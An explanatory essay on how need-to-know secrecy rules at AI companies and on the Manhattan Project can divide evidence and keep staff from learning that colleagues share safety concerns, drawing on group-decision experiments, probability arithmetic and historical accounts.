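# Need-to-know rules at AI companies and whether staff can compare their concerns about danger

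## What need-to-know rules are and what they can hide

Under a need-to-know rule, people get information only if their own task requires it. The practice comes from government. In the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, *need-to-know* means that someone who already holds official information has decided that another person requires it for official duties. Seniority or a reputation for discretion alone does not qualify anyone. A related practice, compartmentalization, divides an organization's information into parts, each open only to named people. NIST describes it as a way to control access more finely than classification levels can. Fortune (2026) reported that intelligence agencies and armed forces depend on both practices to reduce the risk of leaks.

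Companies that build advanced AI systems have similar rules because spies and competitors want their models and the methods that produced them. A finished model is a very large file of numbers learned in training, called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Even organizations at the edge of the industry attract attackers. In August, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and gets access to some of them before release, disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and that it had caught attackers systematically probing its systems in May. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that OpenAI limits who may see sensitive algorithms and discuss projects, a practice called "information tenting", because it believes Chinese rivals are stealing its advances.

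Need-to-know rules that guard against spies also limit what each employee sees and whom each may talk to. This can be a problem before a model's release, when employees may be the only people in a position to notice that it is dangerous. Whether the rules hide anything important depends heavily on what the company restricts.

### A written rule, step by step

AI companies rarely publish their internal access rules in full. Conjecture, a startup working on AI safety, published most of its own in July 2022 as *Internal Infohazard Policy*. The policy is no longer current, but it shows unusually clearly how such rules work. It defined an infohazard as information that would speed up progress towards AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The aim was to prevent leaks, mostly accidental ones. The policy did not cover embarrassing information or defense against spies, which Conjecture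 left for later.

Suppose a researcher wanted to start a project. The project's leader met the "infohazard coordinator", who was Connor Leahy, the chief executive. They went over what information the project covered, where it already existed in writing, who knew about it and who should. Then they chose one of three labels:

- *Secret* meant that only individuals on a written list could know. Members could tell a colleague that they worked on secret projects and nothing more, unless the group had agreed in writing that some detail was safe to share.
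- *Private* meant that named groups could know, including groups at other organizations. Conjecture told staff to use this label sparingly because its edges were fuzzy.
- *Public* meant anyone.

To share a secret with someone new, a member raised the idea with the project leader and then told the rest of the group, who could object. Leahy settled objections and could veto the idea even if everyone in the group agreed.

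Restricting information was much easier than releasing it. Anyone could ask for a new project to start as secret, and Leahy had to agree unless he could show that the matter was complicated. Moving a project from secret to private required the consent of Leahy and every member. Publishing it required every member's consent again, plus the consent of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Staff signed nondisclosure agreements. Leahy decided whether a leak was intentional, and an intentional leak meant immediate dismissal.

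Conjecture's reason for these rules was that "trust does not scale". If *n* people each independently keep a secret with probability *p*, the chance that all of them keep it is *pⁿ*. Conjecture calculated this for 30 people. If each is 99% reliable, the chance is 74%, but it falls to 21% at 95% reliability and 4% at 90%. With only five people at 95%, it is about 77%. Real people don't leak independently or equally often, so the exact numbers mean little, but it is hard to dispute that a secret is less likely to be kept when more people know it.

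Conjecture openly acknowledged the drawbacks of its policy. Its staff wrote that an organization relies on sharing information to direct its research, oversee it and avoid duplicating work. They also expected secrecy to be emotionally hard, because most employees socialized mainly with coworkers. Their possible remedies included adding to a secret group a trusted person who would know the outline of the work but none of the technical detail. Two employees volunteered as confidants, and the whole company was to discuss the policy every quarter.

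Two researchers on separate secret projects might each have been disturbed by something they had seen. Under the policy, neither would ideally have known that the other's project existed. Conjecture kept secrets out of writing by default, so there was little to find by accident. Only Leahy had access to everything, so he would have had to notice any danger that showed up only when the two projects were compared. This is an inference from the policy's design, not a report of anything that went wrong at Conjecture.

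METR (2026) described a similar current policy in February, with six levels running from public to "internally siloed". Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it writes, but more of the staff can see METR's own methods and test tasks. The restriction therefore depends on the kind of information, and a company can set its own rules the same way.

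### Five kinds of restricted information

The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights, because a company cannot take back a stolen copy and the thief can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Employees who can't copy the weights lose very little of their ability to judge the danger, since they can still question the model, read its test results and argue about its release. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need closer access, but they can run their experiments on guarded machines. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a similar arrangement for the whole public. Outsiders would know what the latest systems can do and could criticize the case for their safety, while the weights would be kept from terrorists.

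Algorithmic secrets are model designs and training methods that a competitor could reuse without the weights. A leak gives away a lead that may have taken years of research to build. It is harder to judge how much staff lose when these secrets are kept from them. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post from the safety group Redwood Research, argued that such secrets have rarely mattered for safety. In their view, no publicly known change in model architecture since GPT-1, OpenAI's early language model, is important for understanding whether AI systems will pursue the goals their makers intend. They named exceptions, including the training of models to reason in a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which people can read to monitor it. OpenAI was at first secretive about that method. Buck would still like to know how far current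 training puts pressure on what appears in the chain of thought. This matters because a training method could make the written reasoning a worse guide to the model's behavior, and an employee who saw only the finished model might not be able to tell.

Product plans cover unreleased models, launch dates and deals. If they leak, the company mostly loses money and the element of surprise. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that it used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from prospective hires. Staff who can't see the plans may not know that a model exists, or that it will launch before a test they think essential. A model can exist for months before its launch. OpenAI finished the main phase of training GPT-4 about seven months before release,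 as Buck and Anders recalled, though they think competition has since shortened such gaps.

Safety findings, meaning test results and incident reports, are the most direct evidence of danger. Some are dangerous to publish, such as a working method for getting past a released model's safeguards. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post that draws on accounts from current and former staff, gives further reasons for withholding findings. It considers some legitimate, such as the risk that preliminary results cause false alarm, and others self-interested, such as avoiding bad publicity and wanting to be "the only safe lab". The post is mostly about what companies withhold from outsiders, and unpublished findings may still circulate freely within a company. Where they don't, colleagues lack that evidence. It is unclear how much it would change their minds. Some company employees Buck knew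 had moderately changed their views on the risk after learning how models are trained and how problems get fixed, while others told him that this hadn't changed their views much.

A competitor can't train a model with employees' opinions about risk, but a leaked opinion can embarrass a company, draw a regulator's attention or reveal a secret. METR asks its staff to avoid saying, for example, that no lab is close to being able to do a certain task, because such a remark from someone with inside access reveals information about unreleased models. Staff can still make specific points based on public information. The concern is reasonable, but a company that restricted conversations among its own staff in the same way would take away their means of finding out who else is worried.

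### Evidence loss and comparison loss

These restrictions can do two kinds of harm. One is evidence loss, in which no one person has enough of the evidence to see a danger. For example, an elderly man lives alone. His daughter notices an unpaid bill, a neighbor sees him hesitate on the way home, and the pharmacist fills the same prescription twice. Each puts it down to a bad day, so none of them has a worry to share yet.

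Comparison loss happens when people are worried but cannot learn that others are too. For example, suppose several parents use the same childminder but collect their children at different hours. Each has seen enough to feel uneasy but wonders whether they are being unfair to her. Because the parents never meet, they don't learn that the others are uneasy, and they all keep using her.

To fix evidence loss, someone has to bring the facts together, and those may be the facts the company has good reason to protect. Comparison loss may be fixable just by letting staff know that other people are worried, without sharing any technical detail. In practice the two remedies overlap, because a colleague's alarm also suggests that the colleague has seen something.

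### Why it matters to know that others worry

Comparison loss is similar to pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view and each believes that the others do not. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) reviews psychologists' research on it. Around 1930, in an early study, Daniel Katz found that most white fraternity members he surveyed had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet consistently voted to exclude them. They thought most other members objected. A more familiar case is a lecture where confused students ask no questions, each taking the others' silence as a sign of understanding.

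Now suppose those students find out that half the room is confused. They have learned nothing about the lecture, but they now know that a question won't make them look stupid, and that may be enough to get them to raise a hand. An engineer who thinks a safety test wasn't thorough enough is in much the same position. If she learns that six colleagues who read the same results agree with her, she has no new evidence about the model, but she can expect to be taken more seriously if she speaks up, because a manager can dismiss one objector more easily than seven.

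It also matters how she learns it. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of the idea in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*. Geurts (2024) illustrates the related idea of common ground with emails. Betty can tell Fred and Barney that she will be in town tomorrow by emailing them separately or together. Both men learn the same thing about Betty either way, but each can count on the other knowing it only if she emails them together.

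A standard puzzle shows why it can matter whether people know what others know. Two diners both have sauce on their faces, and each sees only the other's face. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, which both can already see, and asks anyone who knows that their own face is messy to wipe it. Neither does, but each can now reason that if their own face were clean, the other diner would have seen no mess, concluded that the mess was their own, and wiped. So when the cook asks again, both wipe. Without the announcement, they couldn't reason this way, because neither could be sure that the other had seen any mess. The cook has to be telling the truth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge*. In an office, the equivalent would be a count of worried staff that the staff believe.

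Some evidence indicates that this carries over to real behavior less than the puzzle would lead one to expect. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, a 2025 study, covered 3,653 adults in 11 countries and found that people in every country underestimated how many others believed in human-caused climate change. Telling them the true figure changed little, except for a slight rise in willingness to voice the opinion (0.05 on the study's standardized scale, with an interval that included zero). A workplace where seven people could jointly refuse to sign off on something differs from a national public, but the result is still discouraging for anyone who expects a staff survey to prompt many objections.

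### Silence with other causes

Access rules are one way pluralistic ignorance can arise. The sociologist Robert Merton tied it to groups whose members have little chance to observe one another, which describes a compartmentalized company fairly well. But Miller recounts that he and Cathy McFarland disputed this condition. Bystanders at an emergency and students in a classroom, they argued, mislead each other because they can see each other. Removing all access rules would not prevent that kind of pluralistic ignorance. Little research shows which cause dominates in which settings. *Sources of Pluralistic Ignorance*, a review of the field, found that few researchers had considered the causes systematically.

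Some employees know that their colleagues are worried and still keep quiet. They may fear dismissal, or have signed a contract that forbids them to speak. Engineers who hold a lot of company equity also have an obvious financial reason not to make trouble, and a source told Axios that they often worry their good fortune might end. Social pressure can also silence people without any rule. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, reported pushback there when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk, according to *On closed-door AI safety research*. Leo Gao, who worked at the same company, felt no such pressure, though he warned that the average colleague who tried to do his work might not agree.

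An access rule limits what a person can find out, while fear, contracts and money limit what that person is willing to say, but both look like silence from outside. Conjecture's policy combined access lists, nondisclosure agreements and the threat of dismissal, so an observer could not have told which of them kept an employee there silent. A better test is to look at people inside the same compartment, who share the same facts and are allowed to talk freely to each other. If they are worried, know that the others are too, and still don't raise their concerns, the need-to-know rule is probably not what is stopping them.

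## Experiments and arithmetic on evidence divided among people

Psychologists have studied something close to evidence loss since the 1980s, though with students rather than companies that keep secrets. They usually use a hidden profile, a decision task in which the best answer becomes clear only when group members pool facts that each holds alone.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked students at Miami University to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a profile of 16 facts. Candidate A was designed to be the best, with eight facts that other students had rated as desirable, while B and C had four each. All three had four undesirable facts. The students read about the candidates on their own, handed back their sheets, and met in groups of four to agree on a choice.

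In some groups, everyone read all the facts. In the others, each student's sheet listed all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, a different two for each student. One version of these sheets also listed all of B's good points and only one of his bad ones, so B looked much better than A. Together, the four students still had every fact, and the experimenters had warned them that their sheets might differ.

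Groups chose A 83% of the time when everyone had read everything (18 groups) and 18% of the time when the facts were divided (38 groups). Discussion didn't correct the students' first impressions. In the version that made B look good, support for A fell from 25% of students before discussion to 20% afterwards, while support for B rose from 61% to 75%. The seven groups with divided facts that chose A each happened to include at least two members who had favored him from the start.

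In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 of these experiments in a meta-analysis. Groups with divided facts were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone knew everything, according to a summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. "Eight times less likely" could refer to probabilities or to odds, but the gap is large either way. If fully informed groups succeed 80% of the time, groups with divided facts would succeed 10% of the time on the first reading and 33% on the second.

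*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) found a smaller effect when it tested human groups on three new tasks. In one task, four people choose between three places of refuge. Only one person knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The two facts rule out the bridge only when combined. Across the tasks, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. Discussion helped considerably, but the groups still fell well short of what their combined information allowed.

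### Why groups discuss what everyone already knows

Part of the explanation is simple probability. A fact comes up if at least one person remembers it and mentions it, so facts that more people know are more likely to come up, even if nobody is hiding anything. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of bringing it up. A fact known to one person then comes up 30% of the time, and a fact known to four people comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴).

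Stasser and Titus added a second bias, towards whatever people already prefer. Members more easily remember facts that support their favorite, and they feel expected to argue for it. When the commonly known facts favor the wrong candidate, both biases push the group towards him. After discussion, students in the groups with divided facts remembered more good points about the winner than before, although most of them had already read those points on their own sheets.

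A group most needs to hear the facts that only one member knows. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts that everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

It is less clear whether sharing every fact would be enough. Li and colleagues tested this with groups of AI agents, which they could force to disclose what they knew. On 18 tasks, groups of agents running GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, were right 3.7% of the time after ordinary discussion. When each agent had to state all its information in the first round, they were right 92.6% of the time. People may be more stubborn than the agents. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) found that most individuals missed the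 correct answer if their initial information had misled them, because they judged information by how well it fitted the preference they had already formed. An engineer who has believed for months that a model is safe might not change her mind when she sees another team's results.

### What the experiments can say about secrecy

The subjects in these experiments could talk freely. A need-to-know rule restricts discussion, so one would expect groups under such a rule to do worse, but none of these experiments tested one. The scores before and after discussion give a rough idea of how much might be lost if people couldn't talk. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, scores rose by 26 percentage points after discussion, a gain that a ban on talking would have prevented. In the 1985 experiment, discussion didn't improve scores, so a ban wouldn't have lowered them.

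Colleagues may also do better than students who have just met. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups of three a crime to solve. When each member held unique clues, groups in which at least two members knew each other were more likely to name the right suspect than groups of strangers. Strangers did best when everyone had all the clues. Initial disagreement might also help, though the evidence conflicts. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, studied 135 groups and described dissent as improving decisions. Stasser and Titus had expected the same but did not find it. Their groups chose A 12% of the time when the sheets split members between B and C, and 24% of the time when all the sheets favored B, a difference that could be due to chance.

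A bigger reason for caution is that researchers design hidden profiles to mislead, and dividing up evidence doesn't always mislead people. Stasser and Titus imagined three people who hold seven points for option A and four for option B between them, all equally convincing. If each person knows three points for A and two for B, everyone starts out preferring A, and the group gets the right answer even without discussion. But if each person knows all four points for B and only three for A, everyone starts out wrongly preferring B.

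Nobody has measured how often evidence about a new AI model falls into that second pattern. A company would come close to it if good news circulated freely but each worrying test result stayed with the team that ran the test.

### Four teams and one dangerous model

A small calculation shows how much this kind of division can hide. Suppose a company has built a new model and everyone agrees, before testing, that there is a 5% chance it is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 19. Four teams each run a different test, and each gets a worrying result that is three times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. The results are independent in the sense that, if we already knew whether the model was dangerous, learning one team's result would not help us predict another's.

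Each result then multiplies the odds of danger by three:

| Findings known | Odds of danger | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One | 3 to 19 | 3/22, about 14% |
| Two | 9 to 19 | 9/28, about 32% |
| Three | 27 to 19 | 27/46, about 59% |
| Four | 81 to 19 | 81/100, or 81% |

Suppose any team would object to the release if it thought danger was more likely than not. Each team knows only its own finding, puts the chance of danger at 14%, and doesn't object. If any three teams had compared results, they would have put it at 59% and objected. Every team reasoned correctly and none kept quiet out of fear, so the evidence was lost only because it was divided among them.

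A manager who isn't allowed to circulate the findings might instead average the teams' estimates. All four estimates are 14%, so the average is also 14%, which looks like a consensus that the model is probably fine. The average is badly wrong because it doesn't account for each team having reached 14% for a different reason.

The manager can make better use of the same four numbers by combining the strength of each team's evidence. Every team started from odds of 1 to 19 and ended at 3 to 19, so each team's evidence tripled the odds. Multiplying the four threes together gives 81, and applying that to the starting odds gives 81 to 19, or 81%. The manager gets the full answer without any team disclosing what it tested or found. A private poll could collect the estimates. Anyone who sees a team move from 5% to 14% still learns that it found something and roughly how worrying it was, but for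 most purposes that is a much smaller disclosure than the finding itself.

### When the combined number is wrong

The method fails if the teams' evidence overlaps. Suppose all four teams had read the same test report and had no findings of their own. There would be only one piece of evidence, so the right answer would be 14%. Multiplying the four estimates would still give 81%, because it would count the same report four times.

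Overlap in what people know can even reverse their conclusion. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each knows one exonerating piece that the others don't. Each therefore leans towards guilt, though there is more exonerating evidence in total. Suppose they start from even odds and each piece shifts the odds by a factor of three. Each person then believes the suspect is 75% likely to be guilty. Combining their opinions as if they were independent raises this to 96%, but the five pieces of evidence together give a probability of only 25%.

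People make a similar mistake without using a formula. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* links groups' failures to the repetition of shared arguments in discussion and to people's failure to correct for it. An argument heard from three colleagues feels stronger than one heard once, even if all three got it from the same memo.

The calculation depends on teams using separate evidence, and need-to-know rules make this more likely by keeping teams apart. But the rules also make any remaining overlap harder to spot. Two teams might each believe they had found something new when a fault in one shared testing tool had produced both results.

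Reassuring results have to count too. Suppose each test gives a worrying result for 60% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, which fits the factor of three. A clean result then occurs for 40% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones, so it halves the odds of danger. If four more teams had run such tests and got clean results, the probability of danger would be about 21%, but a manager who heard only from the worried teams would still put it at 81%.

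The teams also have to agree on a starting estimate of the chance of danger. If one team had privately started at 20%, its finding would raise its estimate to 43%. The manager, assuming the team started at 5%, would read 43% as very strong evidence and arrive at a combined figure of 95%. Part of that figure would come from the team's general pessimism, which the manager had mistaken for a test result.

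### Ten worried people in one room or two

Comparison loss requires a different kind of calculation. People may already have all the evidence they need, so the calculation is about how many of them will say what they think.

The usual tool for this is a model from sociology. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) proposed that each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. His main example was a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and those two bring in the third, until everyone is rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. Granovetter imagined newspapers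 describing the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, although the two crowds are almost identical.

An employee's threshold for raising a concern is the number of colleagues they must see raise one first. Suppose ten worried employees, one at each threshold from 0 to 9, are all in one room. The person with threshold 0 speaks, the person with threshold 1 follows, and so on until all ten have spoken.

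Suppose an access rule separates the people with even thresholds from those with odd thresholds, so that neither group can hear the other. In the even group, the person with threshold 0 speaks, but nobody else does, because the next person needs to see two others speak and has seen only one. In the odd group, nobody is willing to go first. Management hears one complaint instead of ten and could easily conclude that the other nine employees are content.

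No other split of these ten people would do more damage. If the people with thresholds 0 to 4 had shared a room, five would have spoken. But when each threshold is a number of people, dividing a group can never produce more speakers than keeping everyone in one room, because a wall can only reduce the number of speakers each person sees.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, distinguish absolute thresholds, which depend on how many people have joined, from relative ones, which depend on what percentage have. With relative thresholds, the people who hold back discourage others from joining. An employee who fears being fired might mostly want safety in numbers, which suggests an absolute threshold. One who doubts her own judgment might look at how many colleagues seem unconcerned, which suggests a relative one.

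Separation can help people of the second sort. Suppose the ten employees' thresholds are percentages of the room, from 0% to 90%, and a second person at 20% replaces the person at 10%. If all ten share a room, only one person speaks, because one speaker is 10% of the room and that isn't enough for anyone else. If the five people with the lowest thresholds have their own room, one speaker is 20% of it, so the two people at 20% join in and the other two follow, making five speakers instead of one. A small team that is sympathetic to a concern may raise it more readily than the same people would at a meeting of the whole company.

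The result in the ten-person room depends on thresholds that rise in perfectly even steps, which real groups are unlikely to have. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 are drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, at most one person riots in just over half of them, usually because nobody in the crowd is willing to start. So removing a company's need-to-know rules wouldn't guarantee that anyone spoke up.

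Real people are also less consistent than the model assumes, and this can help. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups of 100 whose average threshold was 25%. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, nearly everyone joined in about a quarter of the groups, and the rest stalled. When people sometimes acted too early or held back too long, with an average error rate of about 3%, everyone joined in almost every group, because someone would eventually act early and prompt others to follow. Errors helped far less in groups of ten, which tend to have wider gaps between thresholds and fewer people who might act early by mistake. That is a reason to worry about small compartments in particular, though these are computer simulations and no one has tested them on engineers with something to lose.

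The threshold model works the same way whether or not the first speaker is right. Granovetter listed rumors among its applications, where a person's threshold is the number of people they must hear a story from before repeating it. Separation helps if the employee with threshold 0 has misread a test result, because the mistake leads to ten objections in a single room but only one when the employees are split into even and odd thresholds. The damage would be worse if a manager treated the ten objections as independent findings, when nine of the ten employees had spoken only because others had.

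## The Manhattan Project, 1942–1945

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, ran under a strict need-to-know rule, and its records contain examples of evidence loss and comparison loss. Physicists and chemists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago studied chain reactions. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the rare form needed for a bomb, from ordinary uranium. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bomb. General Leslie Groves of the US Army took charge of the project in September 1942.

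### Groves's rule

Groves wrote in his memoir that members of the project understood their own part in the effort, "that, and nothing more" (excerpted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his…*, 2025). He tried to control even minor publications because he worried that an enemy could combine scattered facts, which is how intelligence organizations learn much of what they know (excerpted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source of…*, 2025). Groves also thought that limiting what people knew made them more productive by keeping them on their own jobs.

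*Security and the Manhattan Project*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, traces compartmentalization in atomic research back to 1940, two years before General Leslie Groves took command. The program's leaders gave the Army control of the program in 1942 partly because they thought the Army could best enforce secrecy in wartime.

Some of the scientists had wanted secrecy even earlier. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who later complained about Groves's rule, recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that in early 1939 he asked colleagues in America, Britain and France not to publish evidence that a chain reaction might be possible, because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. A group in Paris published anyway. In the spring of 1940 he asked Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement of how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, the particles that carry a chain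 reaction. Fermi lost his temper, but their dean at Columbia University took Szilard's side. Withholding the measurement may have mattered a great deal, because German physicists later got a misleading result for graphite, which the American figure might have corrected, and turned to heavy water, which was much harder to obtain.

That same spring, the chairman of the government's uranium committee wanted to keep Szilard and Fermi out of a meeting about their own research because the subject was secret. After some confusion, both attended.

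Under Groves, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission, according to the Nuclear Museum. William Wilcox, a chemist at Oak Ridge, recalled in the museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2006) that he had to call the uranium he worked with "Tuballoy" or risk imprisonment. Ordinary workers saw huge amounts of material enter the plants and nothing come out.

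Scientists generally knew more. Howard Gest, who worked on plutonium chemistry at Oak Ridge, called it "ridiculous mythology" that only a few top people knew what the project was for. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he recalled that scientists at his laboratory formed an association to discuss the bomb and the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

The barriers between groups at Chicago also had gaps. The physicist Richard Feynman, then a graduate student at Princeton, visited before Los Alamos was ready, with instructions to learn about every group's problems. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman said that he suggested a different approach to one problem, and the man explaining it to him solved it in half an hour after three months of work. Feynman then returned to Princeton and told his colleagues what the bomb would be like. His stories are funny and usually flatter him,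 so the details deserve some caution, but the trip shows that the project's leaders sometimes wanted one person to know about the work of different groups.

### Open discussion inside Los Alamos

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, insisted that his scientists needed weekly colloquia and other exchanges to solve difficult problems. A bomb design was hard to divide into separate jobs because a change in one part could affect the others. Oppenheimer won an exception to the project's need-to-know rules. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, describes an Oppenheimer memo on the laboratory's rules as an attempt at a middle ground between the total exchange most scientists wanted and Groves's "stifling" compartmentalization.

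The exception had limits. Fences surrounded the laboratory, and staff left their outgoing letters unsealed for censors and agreed to let them open incoming ones. Some staff also did not know what the work was for. The Army had recruited technically gifted young men from all over the country to run IBM punch-card machines, which calculated how much energy a bomb would release, but had not told them what the numbers meant.

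When Feynman took over the group, it had finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got special permission from the security officers for Feynman to explain the project to its members. The men became excited, worked nights without supervision and invented better methods. They finished nine problems in the next three months.

Feynman gave the explanation most of the credit, but other things changed too. He had replaced a supervisor who became so absorbed in playing with the machines that he stopped supervising anyone, and the group began running two or three problems at once. But some of the improvements came from the men themselves, who probably couldn't have improved a calculation they didn't understand. At least in this case, Groves's belief that people worked better when they knew only their own part seems wrong.

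### The storage hazard at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge had trouble measuring how much uranium-235 its samples contained, even though Los Alamos kept sending instructions. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, decided he had to go and watch. The Army objected because it wanted to keep Los Alamos's information in one place, but he eventually went. According to Feynman, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, which was uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once the uranium was purified, and when they said they would, he asked whether it would explode.

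The workers at Oak Ridge had no idea that the uranium solution they were handling might explode. The Army complained that Segrè should never have been allowed to visit, because now the workers were upset.

The Army had considered the danger. It knew that a bomb needed something like 20 kilograms of uranium-235 and that the plant would never hold that much purified material. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. In a solution, a chain reaction can therefore start with a small fraction of the amount needed for a bomb. Feynman, speaking loosely, put it at a hundredth. The radiation from such a reaction could have killed people nearby.

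Scientists at Los Alamos understood slow neutrons but didn't know how Oak Ridge stored its uranium, and the people who stored it didn't know about slow neutrons. Nobody was hiding a worry or afraid to raise one, so this was a fairly pure case of evidence loss. The gap came to light by luck, because Segrè had gone to Oak Ridge about a measurement problem.

Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. One group at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be stored together in solution, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large number of boxes in one room but missed many more on the other side of the same wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so checking each room separately wasn't enough.

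The physical remedy was simply to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keep the boxes farther apart. The dispute was over how much to explain. Oppenheimer had given Feynman the names of technically able people at Oak Ridge who had to attend the meeting and understand the problem. If they weren't there, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety.

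They were there, but a lieutenant told Feynman that the colonel wanted him to give them only the safety rules and leave out the physics. Feynman replied that people couldn't follow a set of rules without understanding how things worked, and repeated Oppenheimer's line about responsibility. The colonel went to the window, thought for five minutes and told him to go ahead.

The colonel's original idea, a list of maximum quantities and minimum distances, was a sensible compromise. It would have revealed less than a lecture on neutrons, and it might have dealt with the hazards Feynman had already found, but the plant was still changing. After the lecture, Oak Ridge set up its own groups to do the calculations and began redesigning its plants.

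A few months later, Feynman returned to check the blueprints for a new plant, which was supposed to stay safe if any one valve got stuck. He didn't know what one symbol on the drawing meant, so he pointed at it and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and confirmed that he had found a flaw, though he had done so by accident. They could recognize it because they knew what they were trying to prevent. Engineers with only a list of rules would probably have had to send the drawing back to Los Alamos.

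Feynman is the source for both his own visit and Segrè's, though he wasn't with Segrè in the plant. If his account is broadly right, the Army only had to relax its rule for one group of people and one area of physics.

### The Chicago poll

By the summer of 1945, Germany had surrendered, and many scientists who had joined the project because they feared a German bomb were uneasy about using the bomb on Japan. In a June 11 report, a committee at Chicago chaired by the physicist James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before representatives of other nations. The committee warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make a nuclear arms race harder to prevent.

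The government had set up a channel for scientists' opinions. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, chaired the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb. Its Scientific Panel consisted of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago work. The panel members reported that their colleagues disagreed, with some favoring a purely technical demonstration and others immediate military use. The members themselves leaned towards military use and could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The officials making the decision therefore knew that some scientists objected, but the panel did not say how many.

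In July, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Metallurgical Laboratory, to find out. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, described how he did it. He went to eight section chiefs individually and asked them to show the questions to some members of their groups. Each voter put the number of a preferred option in an envelope. The options, slightly shortened, were as follows:

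| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapon in the militarily most effective way to bring prompt surrender at minimum cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the US with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
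| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapon publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapons as secret as possible and don't use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels said that about two-thirds of the academic staff voted, not counting one laboratory and the patent division, which he didn't poll. JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's blog, says about 250 people were asked and places the poll before the first atomic bomb test on July 16. Daniels's memo gives the date as Thursday, July 18, but July 18 was a Wednesday.

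People later read the results of Compton's poll in opposite ways. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Oak Ridge district under Groves, wrote that 61% had favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting, a total he reached by adding the first two options. In 1960, *U.S. News and World Report* said that 72% had wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before the bomb was used in combat. It added the second and third options, so both totals include the 69 people who chose the second.

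The second option didn't define a "military demonstration in Japan", so one scientist could have chosen it while picturing a bomb on an isolated naval base, and another while picturing one on a city. Even so, Nichols's reading of the vote as support for existing plans is hard to defend, because the scientists could have voted for the militarily most effective use and 127 of the 150 chose something else.

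The polling method protected secrets well. Daniels delivered the questions in person, marked "Secret", then collected and destroyed every copy. But he reported the results to Compton in a memo that included no plan for telling the scientists who had voted. A scientist who wanted a demonstration could have taken part without learning that most colleagues wanted one too. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the figures after the war.

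### Szilard's petition

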